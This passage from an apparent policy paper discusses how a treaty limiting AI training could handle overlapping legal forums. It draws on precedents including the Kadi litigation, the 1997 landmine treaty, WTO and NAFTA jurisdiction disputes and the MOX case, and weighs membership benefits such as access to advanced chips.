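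Individuals can also benefit from overlapping institutions. Morse and Keohane treat the *Kadi* litigation as a case of one institution challenging another, because European judges pushed the Security Council to improve its terrorism sanctions. By 2013, the new ombudsperson's procedure had led to the removal of 26 people from the sanctions list, and only three requests had been refused. Researchers wrongly accused under an AI treaty might need similar outside pressure.

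A new forum can also end a deadlock. Talks on landmines had stalled under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states are now discussing autonomous weapons. Supporters of a ban negotiated separately, signed a treaty in December 1997 and brought it into force in less than two years. The United States, China and Russia opposed it. The treaty saves lives even without them, because each member that clears its minefields makes its own people safer. An AI training limit that left out the United States and China would protect its members far less.

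### Reducing the harmful uses

Negotiators could give one body exclusive jurisdiction, as EU law does for disputes between member states. Or they could let the complaining state choose a forum but bar it from trying another afterwards, as NAFTA did for many trade disputes. Neither clause would bind states outside the treaty, so C could still go to the WTO. The WTO may not respect such a clause even between parties to the treaty. In 2006 its Appellate Body ruled that a panel had to hear a dispute over Mexican soft drink taxes, although Mexico argued that the case belonged under NAFTA.

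Exclusive jurisdiction also works badly if the chosen body cannot reach a decision. Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, argues that because the WTO limits coercion outside the organisation, governments take the hardest trade issues to the WTO and settle easier ones between themselves. Under a similar rule, an AI treaty's hardest disputes would go to an Executive Council where two states can veto decisions. The rule would be safer if an independent panel decided disputes that do not involve force.

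Coordination duties are easier to agree on. A tribunal could be required to pause when another is already considering the same facts, and the treaty body to tell the WTO why it considers a chip dangerous. Article 282 of the law of the sea convention is a stronger rule. It gives priority to another procedure if the parties have agreed that it will produce a binding decision on the same dispute. Such a rule can be hard to apply. In a separate opinion in the MOX case (ITLOS, 2001), one judge of the law of the sea tribunal reasoned that Article 282 did not apply because the OSPAR claim was different and narrower. Lawyers for a state that wanted two hearings would therefore try to describe its complaint in two ways.

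If Pratt's argument holds for AI, benefits that only members receive could do more than any rule about courts to keep states from avoiding their obligations. A rival organisation with weaker standards would attract few states if it had no advanced chips to offer. But withholding chips, the strongest incentive to join the treaty, would also give outsiders their best case at the WTO.

Members could also share computing time, safety research and trained inspectors, and help pay each other's legal costs. WTO law would be much less of an obstacle to these benefits than to a chip embargo. The benefits would have to be worth more to a state than the freedom it gives up, and a rival with good chips of its own could match them.
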